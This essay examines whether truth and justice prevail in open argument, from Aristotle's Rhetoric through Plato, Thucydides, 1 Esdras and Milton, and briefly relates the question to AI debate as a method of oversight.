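# The claim that truth and justice prevail in open argument, from Aristotle to AI debate

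## What it means to say that truth wins in open argument

The claim that truth prevails in open argument means that when both sides of a question can state their case and answer each other, listeners will tend to agree with the side that is right. Aristotle made a version of this claim about both truth and justice in the fourth century BC. John Milton used it to argue against the licensing of books in 1644, John Stuart Mill reworked it in 1859, and American lawyers know it as the "marketplace of ideas", which compares public argument to a competitive market. In modern times, people have used it mainly to argue against censorship. Critics reply that many people keep believing false things however freely others contradict them.

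The claim has recently also become a practical question, because some researchers propose to oversee AI systems through AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. This method works only if the system arguing for the correct answer tends to win.

"Truth wins" is shorthand for saying that some people who hear an argument end up believing the true statement instead of a false one. One could make several quite different claims about how often this happens.

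### Three claims behind one slogan

Suppose two neighbours, Ward and Pell, disagree about where their gardens meet. Ward correctly says the line follows the old hedge. Pell says it follows a ditch two metres away, on Ward's side of the hedge. They ask a third neighbour, Orr, to decide after hearing each of them speak and answer the other.

The *tendency claim* is that over many quarrels like this one, people in Orr's position pick the right line more often than the wrong one. The *guarantee claim* is that truth always wins in the end if the argument stays open. The *comparative claim* is that Orr will do better by hearing both men than by hearing only the one whom some authority allows to speak, even if Orr is often wrong either way. Let p(t) be the share of such quarrels in which the judge holds the true view after open argument has run for a time t, and let q(t) be the same share under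 censorship. The tendency claim is that p(t) is above one half when somebody has to act, the guarantee claim is that p(t) approaches 1 as t grows, and the comparative claim is that p(t) is greater than q(t).

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose the neighbour who is in the right wins 70 boundary quarrels in 100, and the other 30 are never corrected because the loser moves away and nobody reopens the matter. The tendency claim is then true, but the guarantee claim is false. The comparative claim is also false if the village could have sent for an official surveyor who lets neither man argue and gets the line right 95 times in 100.

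Now suppose that Orr is a poor judge whom Pell nearly always deceives, but that anyone can reopen the case when new evidence turns up, and that a boundary stone is buried under the hedge. Someone will eventually dig up the stone, and Pell will then have no answer. If that takes forty years, the truth loses every hearing until then and wins permanently afterward. This satisfies the guarantee claim, but it doesn't help Ward, and the surveyor would have found the truth forty years sooner.

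Or suppose the right side wins only 40 times in 100 and no case is ever reopened. Without a hearing, though, Pell's cousin decides after listening only to Pell, and gets the line right 20 times in 100. Here the comparative claim is true and the other two are false, but Ward still has good reason to want the hearing.

A weaker claim, *truth's advantage*, is that being right helps when other things are equal, which they seldom are. Suppose Pell argues better than Ward, and persuades Orr 80 times in 100 when Pell is right and 65 times in 100 when he is wrong. Ward then wins 35 times in 100 when he is right and 20 when he is wrong, so being right adds 15 wins in 100 for either man. But if Ward is right in four arguments out of five, the true side wins only 44 times in 100 (four fifths of 35 plus one fifth of 80). Truth can therefore have an advantage even when the tendency claim is false, and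 it is easy to argue for the advantage and then write as though one had shown the tendency.

Writers on free speech have held each version. In *Facts and the First Amendment*, the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2009) finds the tendency claim, that truth will typically but not necessarily prevail, throughout the tradition. The US Supreme Court has used the language of the guarantee. In 1969 it said that the constitution protects a marketplace of ideas "in which truth will ultimately prevail" (quoted in Blocher (2019), *Free Speech and Justified True Belief*). The word "ultimately" makes that very hard to refute, since a defender can call any present defeat temporary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, few philosophers now believe anything so strong, and Mill probably did not either. On that reading, he thought open discussion was the best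 method available, better than having an arbiter announce the truth and suppress the rest. FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech, makes a similar claim today, that open discussion is more likely than restricted discussion to lead away from error.

The strength of the comparative claim depends on the rival. Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, examine a version on which an unregulated market in speech produces more true belief in total than either government regulation or private regulation outside the market. They conclude that this claim to beat every competitor fails. Beating Pell's cousin is much easier. Courts refuse even correct evidence if it lacks a proper foundation, as Blocher points out, so a defender of open argument has to decide whether a trial is an example of the method or one of its rivals.

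### What any version has to specify

Somebody has to judge who wins an argument. Mill thought that the clash of opinions benefited "the calmer and more disinterested bystander" and had little hope for the committed partisan, so his judge is Orr, and it matters less whether Pell ever changes his mind. But a public is not much like Orr. Goldman and Cox observe that the open market for ideas has nothing like a jury, which the system selects to decide for everyone. They add that even a jury's verdict is an action and not a belief, and that jurors may vote as they do to send a message.

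Without a single judge, we have to count how many people believe the truth, and it is not obvious how to count. People who speak loosely of truth prevailing often skip this step. Schauer imagines a society of a hundred people in which 20 believe some truth, 10 believe its denial and 70 have no view. In another society, 40 believe the truth, 50 believe the denial and 10 have no view. If the first became the second after a long public argument, did truth win? Twice as many people would believe it, but it would lose a vote by ten, where before it would have won by ten. Schauer (2017), in *Free Speech, the Search for Truth, and the Problem of Collective Knowledge*, returned to the question of what it means for a society to advance when some members take up truths that others are dropping.

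The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave one of the more exact accounts of what makes an argument "open", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out as rules. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, to stop people from doing these things. If Pell holds the mortgage on Ward's house, the argument is not open in this sense, even if Ward may speak as long as he likes. An open argument is also different from a market. Shiffrin (1986), in *Marketplace of Ideas*, points to people who had sought access to American broadcasters and newspapers and argued that truth cannot emerge in a market whose gatekeepers keep it out.

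The more conditions a defender places on what counts as open argument, the easier it becomes to say, whenever truth loses, that the argument was not really open. With enough conditions, no evidence can count against the claim, and it has very little content. A useful test requires the defender to set the conditions before anyone knows who won.

Most versions of the claim are weakest in explaining why being right would help Ward. Presumably it helps because some facts, such as the measurements in the deed or the age of the hedge, fit his story and Pell has to explain them away. Each question from Orr also gives Pell a chance to contradict himself. But Schauer lists many other reasons people accept a proposition, including the speaker's charisma, the fit with what they already believe, repetition, pictures, and whether believing it feels good. For truth to prevail despite these influences,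 a statement's being true must explain a substantial part of who believes it. Schauer thinks that anyone confident that it does must ignore a mass of scientific and marketing research. Rousseau had earlier worried, in a passage that appears in Law & Liberty's *Rousseau’s Contrarian View of the Marketplace of Ideas*, that falsehood can take endless forms and truth only one. Pell can try the ditch, then the line of the old wall, then a promise from Ward's grandfather, while Ward can argue only for the hedge.

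*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by Jones and Bergen (2024), distinguishes rational persuasion, which works openly through evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Evidence should favour Ward, but flattery gives truth no edge because it is just as useful to the other man. Jones and Bergen admit that the line between the two kinds of persuasion is often blurred, as when someone picks only the facts that suit the case. The right side can also win by the wrong means. In an example from Blocher, a prosecutor lies to convict a guilty defendant. The jurors end up with a true belief, but the same lie would have worked as well against an innocent person, so the verdict is no evidence that truth has an advantage.

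Truth can also take time to win, and Pell may have built a garage on the strip before the boundary stone turns up. Mill allowed for this problem. He would have let a newspaper call corn dealers starvers of the poor, but would have allowed punishment for saying it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house, where no one has time to reply. Other delays are much longer. Phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, was very successful with both scientists and the public in the nineteenth century, as Schauer notes, and hardly anyone now believes it. Someone who holds the guarantee claim can count that as a slow success, but truth did not win in time for the people who lived and died believing in phrenology.

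### Finding a truth and spreading it

Suppose Ward has the deed in a drawer. He already knows the answer and needs to convince Orr. If the deed is lost and both men are guessing, argument may instead help by showing Orr what evidence would settle the matter and getting him to dig for it. Neither man needs to know the answer for this to work.

American free-speech writing has tended to treat the discovery of truth and its spread as one process. Blocher quotes both the law professor Zechariah Chafee in 1920 and Justice Louis Brandeis in 1927 on the "discovery and spread" of truth. A 2018 post at Econlib separates the two, arguing that free speech lets the most able people find and exchange truths even when most others hold truth in disdain, but does not make truth popular. *Democracy is not a truth machine* adds ranking as a step between discovery and spread. It argues that the web is very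 good at bringing unorthodox claims to light, but ranks them by how many people like them, without assessing whether they are true.

Evidence about whether truth wins in open argument is therefore poor evidence about whether it spreads among the public, and vice versa. A science may advance through open criticism among a few hundred specialists while the public ignores its results. A truth can also spread without open argument. Most people who know that the sun is about ninety-three million miles away learned it from a teacher or a book and never heard the other side.

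### Why justice is the harder half

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (available in English from the Perseus Digital Library), Socrates says that people settle disagreements about number by arithmetic, and about size or weight by measuring or weighing. He says the disagreements that make people enemies are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad. So far, Ward and Pell have had the easier kind of disagreement, which evidence can settle. But suppose they agree that the deed puts the line at the hedge, and Pell argues that taking back the strip would be unjust because his family has dug and planted it for thirty years while Ward's family never set foot on it. They would then be disagreeing about justice, which no buried stone could settle.

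Socrates then narrows the gap a little. Nobody in a law court argues that a wrongdoer should go unpunished; they argue about who did wrong, what he did and when. Many disputes over justice include a factual dispute that evidence could settle. Others do not, and these matter to the history of the claim because Schauer finds that from Milton to the middle of the twentieth century its defenders were hardly thinking of checkable facts. They wrote about religion, morals and politics, where it is hardest to tell whether truth has prevailed. Mill even conceded that in mathematics there is nothing to be said on the wrong side.

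A distinction made by the American philosopher John Rawls, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice, shows the difficulty. Some procedures guarantee a just result. If whoever cuts the cake must take the last slice, the slices will be equal. Other procedures make a just result likely but not certain. A criminal trial is one of these, because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on what the jury decides. In a third kind, which Rawls calls pure procedural justice, there is no standard for a just result apart from the procedure itself. The encyclopedia's example is a coin toss. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005) uses a lottery, where no ticket deserves to win and the result is fair only because the draw was fair.

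If open argument about justice is like cutting the cake, the guarantee claim is true of it. If it is like a trial, something like the tendency claim may be true. But if it is like a lottery, "the just side won" is always true and uninformative, because we have agreed to call the winning side just. "The truth won" would be uninformative in the same way if we defined factual truth as whatever survives public argument. The mistake is easier to see in the case of factual truth, because the popularity of astrology does not make its predictions any better.

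Socrates asks Euthyphro a question with the same structure: do the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or is it holy because they love it? Euthyphro chooses the first answer, but then cannot say what holiness is. Anyone who thinks that justice prevails in argument must likewise say that the just side wins because it is just, and must then explain what justice is without mentioning who won.

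Habermas offers a middle position. On his principle, a norm can claim to be valid only if it meets, or could meet, with the approval of everyone concerned as participants in a practical discourse. The words "could meet" allow someone to say that an actual majority got it wrong because the people who lost the strip of land had no say or were afraid to speak. But nobody can check this as a surveyor would check a boundary. Applying the test requires judging what people would have agreed to in a discussion that never took place, and Ward and Pell will judge that differently. A later generation can't settle the question either, since its opinions depend partly on who won the earlier argument.

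## Athens: Plato's doubts and Aristotle's claim

In fifth- and fourth-century Athens, citizens settled most public business by arguing in front of a crowd. Any adult male citizen could speak in the assembly. In court, the prosecutor and the defendant each addressed a large jury, whose members then voted without discussing the case. Greece had no professional lawyers, as George Kennedy explains in the preface to his translation of Aristotle's *On Rhetoric* (2007), so most people had to speak for themselves. A man with a good case who spoke badly could lose his property or his life.

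### The case Aristotle had to answer

The sophists were teachers who took fees to prepare people for this kind of public life. One of them, Protagoras, became notorious for promising to make the weaker argument the stronger. That could mean helping a speaker whose case is sound but hard to put, but critics took it to mean making falsehood beat truth. Aristotle illustrates the trick in the *Rhetoric* with a trial for assault. A weak defendant says that a man like him was unlikely to attack anyone, while a strong one says that he was unlikely to do it because he would have known that everyone would suspect him. This defence is as useful to the guilty as to the innocent, so it gives truth no advantage, and Aristotle thought people were right to resent it.

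Gorgias, a Sicilian who came to Athens in 427 BC, made larger claims for speech. His *Encomium of Helen* defends Helen of Troy against the charge that she wrongly left her husband for Paris. If Paris talked her into it, Gorgias says, she was not to blame, because speech acts on the soul as drugs act on the body. Drugs can end an illness or a life, and speeches vary in the same way. He says speech has this power because most people have to rely on opinion, which is unreliable. They would be hard to deceive if they remembered the whole past and foresaw the future. According to a review of Robert Wardy's *The Birth of Rhetoric* (1997) in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Wardy thinks the *Encomium* depends on abolishing the distinction between persuasion and compulsion. If Gorgias is right, hearing both sides is little protection, because listeners don't choose which speech affects them.

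Aristophanes put the sophists' promise on stage in his comedy *Clouds*, first performed in 423 BC. An old man whose son has run up debts on horses wants to learn the argument that will get him out of paying. At Socrates' school, two characters called the Better Argument and the Worse Argument compete to teach the son. The Better Argument recommends modesty, cold baths and respect for one's elders. The Worse Argument replies with questions that start from what everyone accepts. It asks how warm baths can make anyone soft when hot springs are named after Heracles, the bravest of men, and how a mortal can be expected to resist women when Zeus could not. Finally it tells the Better Argument to look at the audience and say what sort of people most of them are. The Better Argument sees that most are debauched, gives up and joins them. Later the son beats his father and argues that it was just,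 and the old man agrees, turning against the school only when the son offers to beat his mother too.

The contest on stage meets most of the conditions for open argument, since both sides speak, each answers the other and nobody threatens anyone. The just side still loses, partly because its opponent makes better use of the audience's own beliefs. Because the play is a comedy, this is not evidence about who won real arguments in Athens.

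The historian Thucydides reports a real debate, although he probably composed much of the wording himself. In 427 BC the assembly voted to kill every man in Mytilene, a city that had rebelled against Athens, and to enslave the women and children. The next day the Athenians had second thoughts and debated the question again. Diodotus, who spoke for mercy, complained (3.43) that they had grown so suspicious of speakers that they distrusted good advice as much as bad. An honest adviser, he said, therefore had to lie to be believed, just as a dishonest one did. His worry differs from Gorgias's because his audience is too wary, and a speaker gains nothing by being honest if listeners discount everybody equally.

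Diodotus won by a narrow margin, and a ship carrying the new decision reached Mytilene just in time to stop the massacre. This could count as a victory for justice in open argument, although Diodotus had told the assembly that it was not a law court and that justice was irrelevant to its decision. He argued that killing everyone would harm Athens, because future rebels would have no reason to surrender. He may have believed this, or he may have been deceiving the assembly, as he had just said good advisers must. If he was deceiving it, the better side won with an argument chosen because it would work, and the result is little evidence of whether justice is persuasive in itself.

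Plato, who knew Socrates and later taught Aristotle, explained in his dialogue *Gorgias* why truth might lose in open argument. The character Gorgias boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of public physician, the orator would win. Socrates makes him admit that this would happen only before people who know nothing about medicine. Since the orator doesn't know medicine either, Socrates concludes that an ignorant speaker can persuade an ignorant audience better than an expert can. Later, Socrates imagines a pastry cook prosecuting a doctor before a jury of children. The cook reminds them of the doctor's bitter drinks and surgery, and the doctor can only reply that he did it all for their health.

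In Plato's example, truth could still win before other judges, because Gorgias concedes that the orator would not beat the doctor among people who understand medicine. Plato objects to argument before judges who cannot tell knowledge from an imitation of it. Socrates adds that nobody could teach so many people about such important matters in a short time.

Time also matters in Plato's *Apology*, his version of the speeches Socrates made at his trial in 399 BC. Socrates had a reputation for making the weaker argument the stronger, and *Preliminary Reflections on the Rhetoric of Aristotle's rhetoric* (2008) counts this among the reasons why Athens tried and executed him. He tells the jurors that his most dangerous accusers are people who spread stories about him when the jurors were children. He cannot call these people to court, question them, or even name them, except for one comic poet.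 After the jury convicts him, he remarks that a change of only thirty votes would have acquitted him. He says he might have convinced the jurors if Athens gave capital trials several days, as some other cities did, because great slanders are hard to dispel in a short time. In the notation of the previous section, he thought that p(t) was low after one day and would have been higher after several.

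### What Aristotle says

Aristotle had studied and worked with Plato for twenty years, and he knew these objections. In the *Rhetoric*, which he wrote for lectures, he defines rhetoric as the ability to see what could persuade in a given case. He complains that earlier handbooks dealt mostly with ways to sway jurors' feelings and ignored the enthymeme. This is a short everyday argument in which the listener supplies whatever is too familiar to mention. For example, to show that Dorieus has won a contest whose prize is a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at Olympia, because everyone knows the prize there.

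The first chapter contains three passages on truth. In the earliest (1355a14-18, by the page, column and line of the standard Greek edition), Aristotle says that we recognise what is true and what resembles the truth by the same ability, and that human beings are by nature well enough equipped for the truth and mostly reach it. He concludes that someone good at finding truth will also be good at finding *endoxa*, the reputable opinions from which public arguments start. His immediate purpose is to show that people trained in logical argument would make good orators, and he gives no evidence for the remark about human nature. It is hard to know how far the remark extends, since people's reliability on everyday matters, such as whether it is raining, may not carry over to political questions like what to do about Mytilene.

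A few lines later (1355a21-24), Aristotle gives his first reason why rhetoric is useful, which is that true and just things are by nature stronger than their opposites. So if they lose, on the usual reading, the speakers on their side must have argued badly and deserve blame. His word for "stronger", *kreittō*, is also the word in Protagoras's promise to make the weaker argument the stronger. Protagoras offered to add strength to an argument, and Aristotle answers that one side already has more. But because Aristotle is recommending lessons in rhetoric, his claim requires that good advocacy can make truth win and that bad advocacy can make it lose.

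Then he says that one should be able to argue persuasively on both sides of a question (1355a29-38), in order to see what the facts are and to refute anyone who argues unfairly, though we must not persuade people of what is wrong. Rhetoric and dialectic (argument by question and answer, which tests a position) are the only arts that draw opposite conclusions. But he holds that the facts do not support both sides equally well, and that what is true and better is easier to prove and more persuasive.

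Aristotle doesn't explain here why the facts should favour one side, but his account of signs in the next chapter suggests a reason. Some signs are infallible. In his example, if a woman is producing milk, she has recently had a child. Others are only suggestive, as fast breathing is of fever, since people without a fever also breathe fast. Someone arguing for a falsehood can find many suggestive signs but no infallible ones, because nothing can be an infallible sign of what isn't so. The true side can therefore use every kind of evidence its opponent can, plus infallible signs. This advantage will seldom decide a case, since Aristotle says that few of the premises in public argument are necessary truths, and a speaker can also lie about whether an infallible sign is present.

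Most public argument uses weaker evidence. In another of Aristotle's examples, a speaker warns that Dionysius is asking for a bodyguard so that he can become a tyrant, because Peisistratus and Theagenes each asked for one and then seized power. If most men who ask for bodyguards go on to seize power, this speaker has more cases to choose from than his opponent. But a speech needs only two or three, and the opponent can probably find that many men who asked for a bodyguard and did not seize power.

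### How translators change the claim

English translations of these passages differ in how strongly they are worded. W. Rhys Roberts's version circulates most widely online, J. H. Freese's is the Loeb edition of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, and Kennedy's is the most recent of the three.

| | Roberts | Freese | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people have | "a sufficient natural instinct for what is true" | "a sufficient natural capacity for the truth" | "a natural disposition for the true" |
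| True and just things | have "a natural tendency to prevail" | are "naturally superior" | are "by nature stronger" |
| When they lose | the fault lies with "the speakers themselves" | they owe it to "their own advocates" | they are "necessarily defeated"; no speaker is blamed |
| True and better things | are "practically always easier to prove" | are "naturally always easier to prove" | are "always more productive of good syllogisms" |

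A wrestler can be stronger than his opponent and still lose because he is ill or untrained. "Stronger" therefore expresses truth's advantage, the claim that being right helps when other things are equal. "A tendency to prevail" suggests the tendency claim, which is about how often truth wins. Many people who quote Aristotle as saying that truth tends to prevail are relying on Roberts's wording. The Greek is closer to Kennedy's version, and it leaves open how often other things are equal.

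The difference in the third row matters more, and part of it depends on a small mark near the start of one Greek word, which makes it mean either "themselves" or "them". Manuscripts in Aristotle's day did not have these marks, so editors have to choose. With "themselves", true and just things lose through their own representatives. With "them", as in Kennedy's version, they lose to their opposites when judgments "are not made in the right way". That could mean the judges are at fault. It could also mean very little, because a judgment made in the wrong way may just be a wrong verdict, and a wrong verdict is already a loss for truth.

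In *Aristotle's Rhetorodicy* (2012), John Thorp complains that scholars have spent their effort on this mark and missed the claim. He notes that William Grimaldi's commentary has a two-page note on the sentence, of which a page and a half is about the mark. A standard French edition turns "easier to prove" into something like "better suited to syllogistic reasoning". In an earlier history of Greek rhetoric, Kennedy made Aristotle say only that arguing both sides "sometimes" reveals the true nature of a case. Thorp thinks Plato's contempt for rhetoric still influences readers so strongly that they cannot take in what Aristotle wrote.

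### The conditions he attaches

Aristotle thought that truth was stronger only under some rules. He approved of courts that forbade speakers to wander from the point, such as the Areopagus, an Athenian court that mainly tried homicides. He compared moving a juror to anger, envy or pity to bending a carpenter's ruler before using it. In his view, a litigant should show only whether the thing happened. Where the law had not already settled whether it was serious or unjust, the juror should decide that for himself.

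Aristotle also wants the law to settle as much as possible in advance. A city can find a few sensible lawmakers more easily than many sensible jurors. Lawmakers can take their time, while jurors must decide at short notice. Lawmakers also deal with general and future cases, whereas jurors judge a particular person, whom they may like, hate or have something to gain from. Taking decisions away from the jury partly answers Socrates' complaint about one-day trials. Although Aristotle says that truth and justice are naturally stronger, he leaves jurors mainly the questions that no lawmaker could foresee, such as whether something has happened or will happen.

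Aristotle expects truth to do better in the assembly than in court. People in an assembly are deciding their own affairs, so a speaker need only show that the facts are as he says. Jurors, who are deciding someone else's affairs, listen for their own pleasure and surrender to one of the litigants instead of judging between them. Aristotle here trusts the listener who has something at stake, whereas Mill would later put his hopes in the disinterested bystander. But a little earlier, Aristotle had said that self-interest clouds the judgment of both assemblymen and jurors. The two remarks are consistent if we distinguish wanting the right answer from wanting a particular answer. Most citizens deciding whether to go to war want to know whether the city will win, but a shield maker may want war either way because he profits from it. Even so, Diodotus was speaking to an assembly about its own affairs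 when he complained that nobody could advise it honestly.

The premises of an argument must also be ones that the audience accepts. Aristotle says that some audiences cannot be taught, so even the most exact knowledge will not easily persuade them, and the speaker has to start from common beliefs. This answers Plato's story of the doctor and the orator, since it implies that the doctor should learn to argue from what the crowd already thinks. Aristotle's definition of *endoxa*, which Freese quotes from the *Topics*, covers beliefs accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the wise (all of them, most of them or the most eminent). Dow (2024), in *Aristotle on Rhetoric and Teaching*, contrasts arguing from accepted beliefs with teaching, where the premises have to be the first principles of the relevant science.

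Arguing from common beliefs helps truth only if those beliefs are mostly true, or at least if their errors don't all favour one side. The Worse Argument in *Clouds* does exactly what Aristotle advises. It draws conclusions from accepted stories about Heracles and Zeus, and the Better Argument cannot answer them without rejecting the stories. When a widely held belief is false, the honest speaker has to choose between using a premise he rejects and starting from one his audience rejects.

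Aristotle makes a larger concession in Book 3. He says that justice requires nothing of a speech beyond proof, and that speakers should neither offend nor entertain, but that they must still attend to delivery because "the corruption of the audience" gives it great power. Being right does not make a speaker's delivery any better. In Book 2 he quotes verses saying that since liars can win belief, we should also expect people to disbelieve many truths. He uses the verses to illustrate a type of argument and does not endorse them, but he evidently expected his students to find them plausible.

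### Whether the claim has a basis

Thorp counts only four earlier commentators who saw the importance of Aristotle's claim about truth, and none went far in explaining why he might have believed it. Thorp offers three reasons, one of which is the structure of debate. Aristotle is thinking of contests in which each side criticises the other, so listeners learn more about the question as the debate goes on. Thorp notes the likeness to Mill's confidence in free debate. Speeches of praise, such as funeral orations, would therefore not favour truth in the same way, since nobody replies to them.

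Thorp also argues from the kind of question that orators discuss. These questions are mostly about what to do and about right and wrong, and Aristotle says repeatedly in his *Ethics* that they do not allow exact answers. A person of practical wisdom chooses well without a rule, which Thorp compares to the knack of telling male chicks from female ones. His remaining argument, which he considers the most important, is that rhetoric deals in the probable, and that the Greek for "probable" in this chapter means "like the truth". A debate has a good chance of showing which side seems true. Thorp says we have to go by what seems true on practical and moral questions because we have no independent access to what is true.

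If this is what Aristotle meant, it is a strong reply to Plato. Plato wanted orators to know the truth before they spoke, whereas on Thorp's account people can debate to find it. But we can check a chick sorter's judgment once the chick grows up, and if our only access to moral truth is what seems true after a debate, we can never check whether debate leads to it. "The just side won" might then mean only that the side won by a fair procedure, as in a lottery.

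Thorp himself points to a weak step, where Aristotle may have moved from "a debate will discover the likely truth" to "a debate will likely discover the truth". The first claim is that debate brings out what seems true on the available evidence, and the second is that this is usually true. Suppose that debate picks the side with the better evidence 90 times in 100, and errs equally often whichever side is right. If the better evidence favours the true side in 80 disputes out of 100, the judges will reach the truth 74 times (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20). If it favours the true side in only 40, they will reach the truth 42 times, and judging the evidence perfectly would lower that to 40. Better argument therefore leads to the truth less often when the evidence favours the false side more often than not. The inference needs the further premise that what seems true to people is mostly true, which Aristotle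 asserts without argument at 1355a14-18.

In a 1981 commentary that Thorp summarises, Larry Arnhart tries to supply it from *endoxa*, or common opinions. He argues that orators have to keep returning to common opinion, which Aristotle thinks is broadly true, so they cannot stray far from the truth. This may explain why a speaker is unlikely to persuade a crowd that fire is cold. It is less helpful when both sides can start from accepted opinions, as they can in most disputes that reach a court or an assembly. People can also accept an opinion because they grew up with it, as Socrates thought his jurors had grown up believing the same slander about him.

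Wardy asks whether Aristotle can consistently hold the claim, since his later chapters explain how to make an audience take probabilities for truths, and one chapter lists fallacies that sound convincing. The review of *The Birth of Rhetoric* summarizes Wardy's paradox as the view that truth ought to win, combined with Aristotle's willingness to help see that it doesn't. Kennedy's explanation is partly that Aristotle reused material from a practical course he had given twenty years earlier and revised it very little. Aristotle can also reply that a speaker who doesn't know the tricks cannot expose them, and that strength, health and wealth can also do great harm when misused. This reply makes it reasonable to teach rhetoric, but it doesn't show that truth still has an advantage once rhetoric is taught. If both sides learn the fallacies, the result depends on whether using them helps the false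 side more than knowing how to expose them helps the true side.

### Whether proof is what persuades

Jamie Dow and Christof Rapp agree that Aristotle put argument at the centre of rhetoric, but disagree about why. Much of their disagreement is about how to read one sentence (1355a5-6), in which Aristotle says that we are most convinced when we think something has been demonstrated. Rapp takes this to mean that proof is the most effective way to make people believe something. In *Pistis and Apodeixis* (2024), Dow takes it to mean that we regard our beliefs as most secure when we think we have a proof. On his reading, rhetoric is worth having because it gives listeners good grounds for what they believe.

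Dow argues that Rapp's reading gives Aristotle a doubtful opinion that Aristotle contradicts elsewhere, when he says that exact knowledge fails to persuade some audiences and that people can hold mere opinions as firmly as others hold knowledge. The reading also gives him a poor argument. Aristotle concludes that everything that persuades is some kind of demonstration, which would not follow from the fact that demonstrations persuade best. The conclusion makes more sense if being convinced always involves thinking that one has good grounds, with demonstration as the best case.

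Aristotle also seems to contradict himself, first calling the enthymeme the most powerful means of persuasion and later giving that place to the speaker's character. Dow resolves this by translating the first remark to mean that the enthymeme most properly deserves the name of proof. Rapp instead separates what ought to count most in a sound art of rhetoric from what counts most with actual audiences.

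Dow's reading of this sentence is the better one, but it weakens the case for the claim about truth. On Rapp's reading, Aristotle could argue that true things are easier to prove, that proof persuades better than anything else, and that true things therefore persuade better. On Dow's reading, the sentence gives no reason to think that proof persuades better than anything else. Aristotle does say separately that true things are more persuasive, but Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that "persuasive" in this chapter means something like persuasive by reason. True things could then be easier to prove, and a charming speaker could still persuade an audience of something false. Aristotle says that character is almost the most effective means of persuasion a speaker has, and that it matters most where certainty is impossible and opinions are divided, as they are in the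 cases that orators argue about.

Dow's wider thesis is that Aristotle defines rhetoric as a skill in giving people proper grounds for conviction, so someone who wins by irrelevant appeals to pity is not practising it. But proper grounds can still support a false conclusion. In Dow's example, a speaker praises Helen for her compassion and mentions her many visits to sick people in hospital, though he knows that on several of them she was collecting debts. Repeated visits to the sick are a good reason to think someone compassionate, so his listeners reason well when they conclude that she is, but they have still been deceived. Aristotle comes close to recommending this when he tells speakers to treat lucky coincidences as if the person they are praising had chosen them. Dow replies that Aristotle was optimistic about popular beliefs and expected them to give opposing speakers more and better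 chances to persuade people of the truth. The benefits of rhetoric as Dow defines it therefore depend on the same unproved premise as Thorp's three grounds and Arnhart's appeal to *endoxa*.

Rapp's own account, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), is more modest. He says Aristotle's art requires speakers to address the point at issue, so that jurors actually judge something. The art is neutral between true and false, even though Aristotle thinks the better side is easier to argue for. This usefully keeps the definition of rhetoric separate from the claim that truth wins. If only speech that favoured the truth counted as rhetoric, truth would do well in rhetoric by definition, and we would learn nothing about Athenian courts.

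### Whether blaming the speakers makes the claim impossible to refute

Suppose someone holds that truth is stronger than falsehood, and that whenever it loses, its advocates are at fault. If Ward loses the boundary case although the line really does follow the hedge, they would conclude that he argued badly, and their only evidence would be that he was right and lost. No verdict could ever count against the claim, because every defeat for truth would be blamed on the speaker's lack of skill.

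Applied to Socrates, the rule makes him responsible for his own conviction. But in the *Apology* he says that he lost because he lacked shamelessness, not words, since he would not weep and plead as the jurors liked defendants to do. Aristotle thinks the law should forbid such methods, so he could reply that the trial failed to meet his conditions and that the jury's judgment was warped. This may well be true, but it means that Aristotle can excuse a defeat for truth by blaming either the speaker or the conditions of the trial.

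Aristotle's comparison with medicine counts against the strict version. At the end of the same chapter he says that the function of rhetoric is to see the available means of persuasion, not to succeed in persuading, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. So a speaker with truth on his side can do everything right and still lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists bias, partisanship, stubbornness and corruption among the things in an audience that no skill can alter. A wrong verdict is therefore not always the speakers' fault. At most, Aristotle can say that a competent advocate with a true case will usually win before listeners who are open to persuasion.

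That claim can be tested if someone measures competence without looking at who won. Aristotle's advice to practise arguing both sides suggests a way to do this. Two speakers would each argue the true side in some hearings and the false side in others, before different judges. Suppose the odds of the true side winning are k × (a/b), where a is the skill of the speaker defending it, b is the skill of the opponent, and k is what truth contributes. When the speakers swap sides, the odds become k × (b/a). Multiplying the two odds gives k², which does not depend on either speaker's skill.

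In the previous section, Ward won 35 times in 100 when he was right, and Pell won 80 times in 100 when he was. The true side's odds were therefore 35 to 65 with Ward defending it and 80 to 20 with Pell. The product of these odds is about 2.15, and k is its square root, so being right multiplied either man's odds of winning by about 1.5. If k had been 1 or below over many such trials, nobody could have blamed the speakers, since each man argued both the true side and the false side. Athenian courts could not have produced this evidence, because each litigant argued only his own side.

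## From Milton to Godwin: truth needs no help from the state

The proverb "great is truth, and it prevails" comes from a story in 1 Esdras, a Greek book that Orthodox churches include in the Bible and Protestants place in the Apocrypha. In *1 Esdras 3*, three bodyguards of King Darius of Persia each write down what they think is strongest, for the king and three Persian nobles to judge. They expect the winner to wear purple, drink from gold cups and sit next to the king. The first guard writes that wine is strongest, and the second that the king is. The third, Zerubbabel, writes that women are strongest but that truth conquers everything.

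Each guard then defends his answer aloud. In the translation at Biblia's *1 Esdras 3:1–7:15*, the second guard points out that men kill, build and plant when the king tells them to, and keep watch while he sleeps. Zerubbabel answers that women give birth to the men who conquer countries and grow grapes. According to Encyclopedia of The Bible's *First Esdras*, he finally argues that wine, kings and women are all unrighteous but there is no unrighteousness in truth, so truth is strong and prevails for ever. The people shout that truth is great and strongest of all, and the proverb is the Latin Bible's version of their shout.

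This is a poor example of truth winning in open argument, since Zerubbabel speaks last and nobody answers him. His conclusion also doesn't follow unless something makes the righteous side win. For Zerubbabel that something is God, whom he blesses at the end as the God of truth. Milton, who turned the old saying into an argument for a free press, relied on the same God. Some writers who repeated his argument over the next two centuries did not, so they needed another reason to expect truth to win.

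### The order Milton attacked

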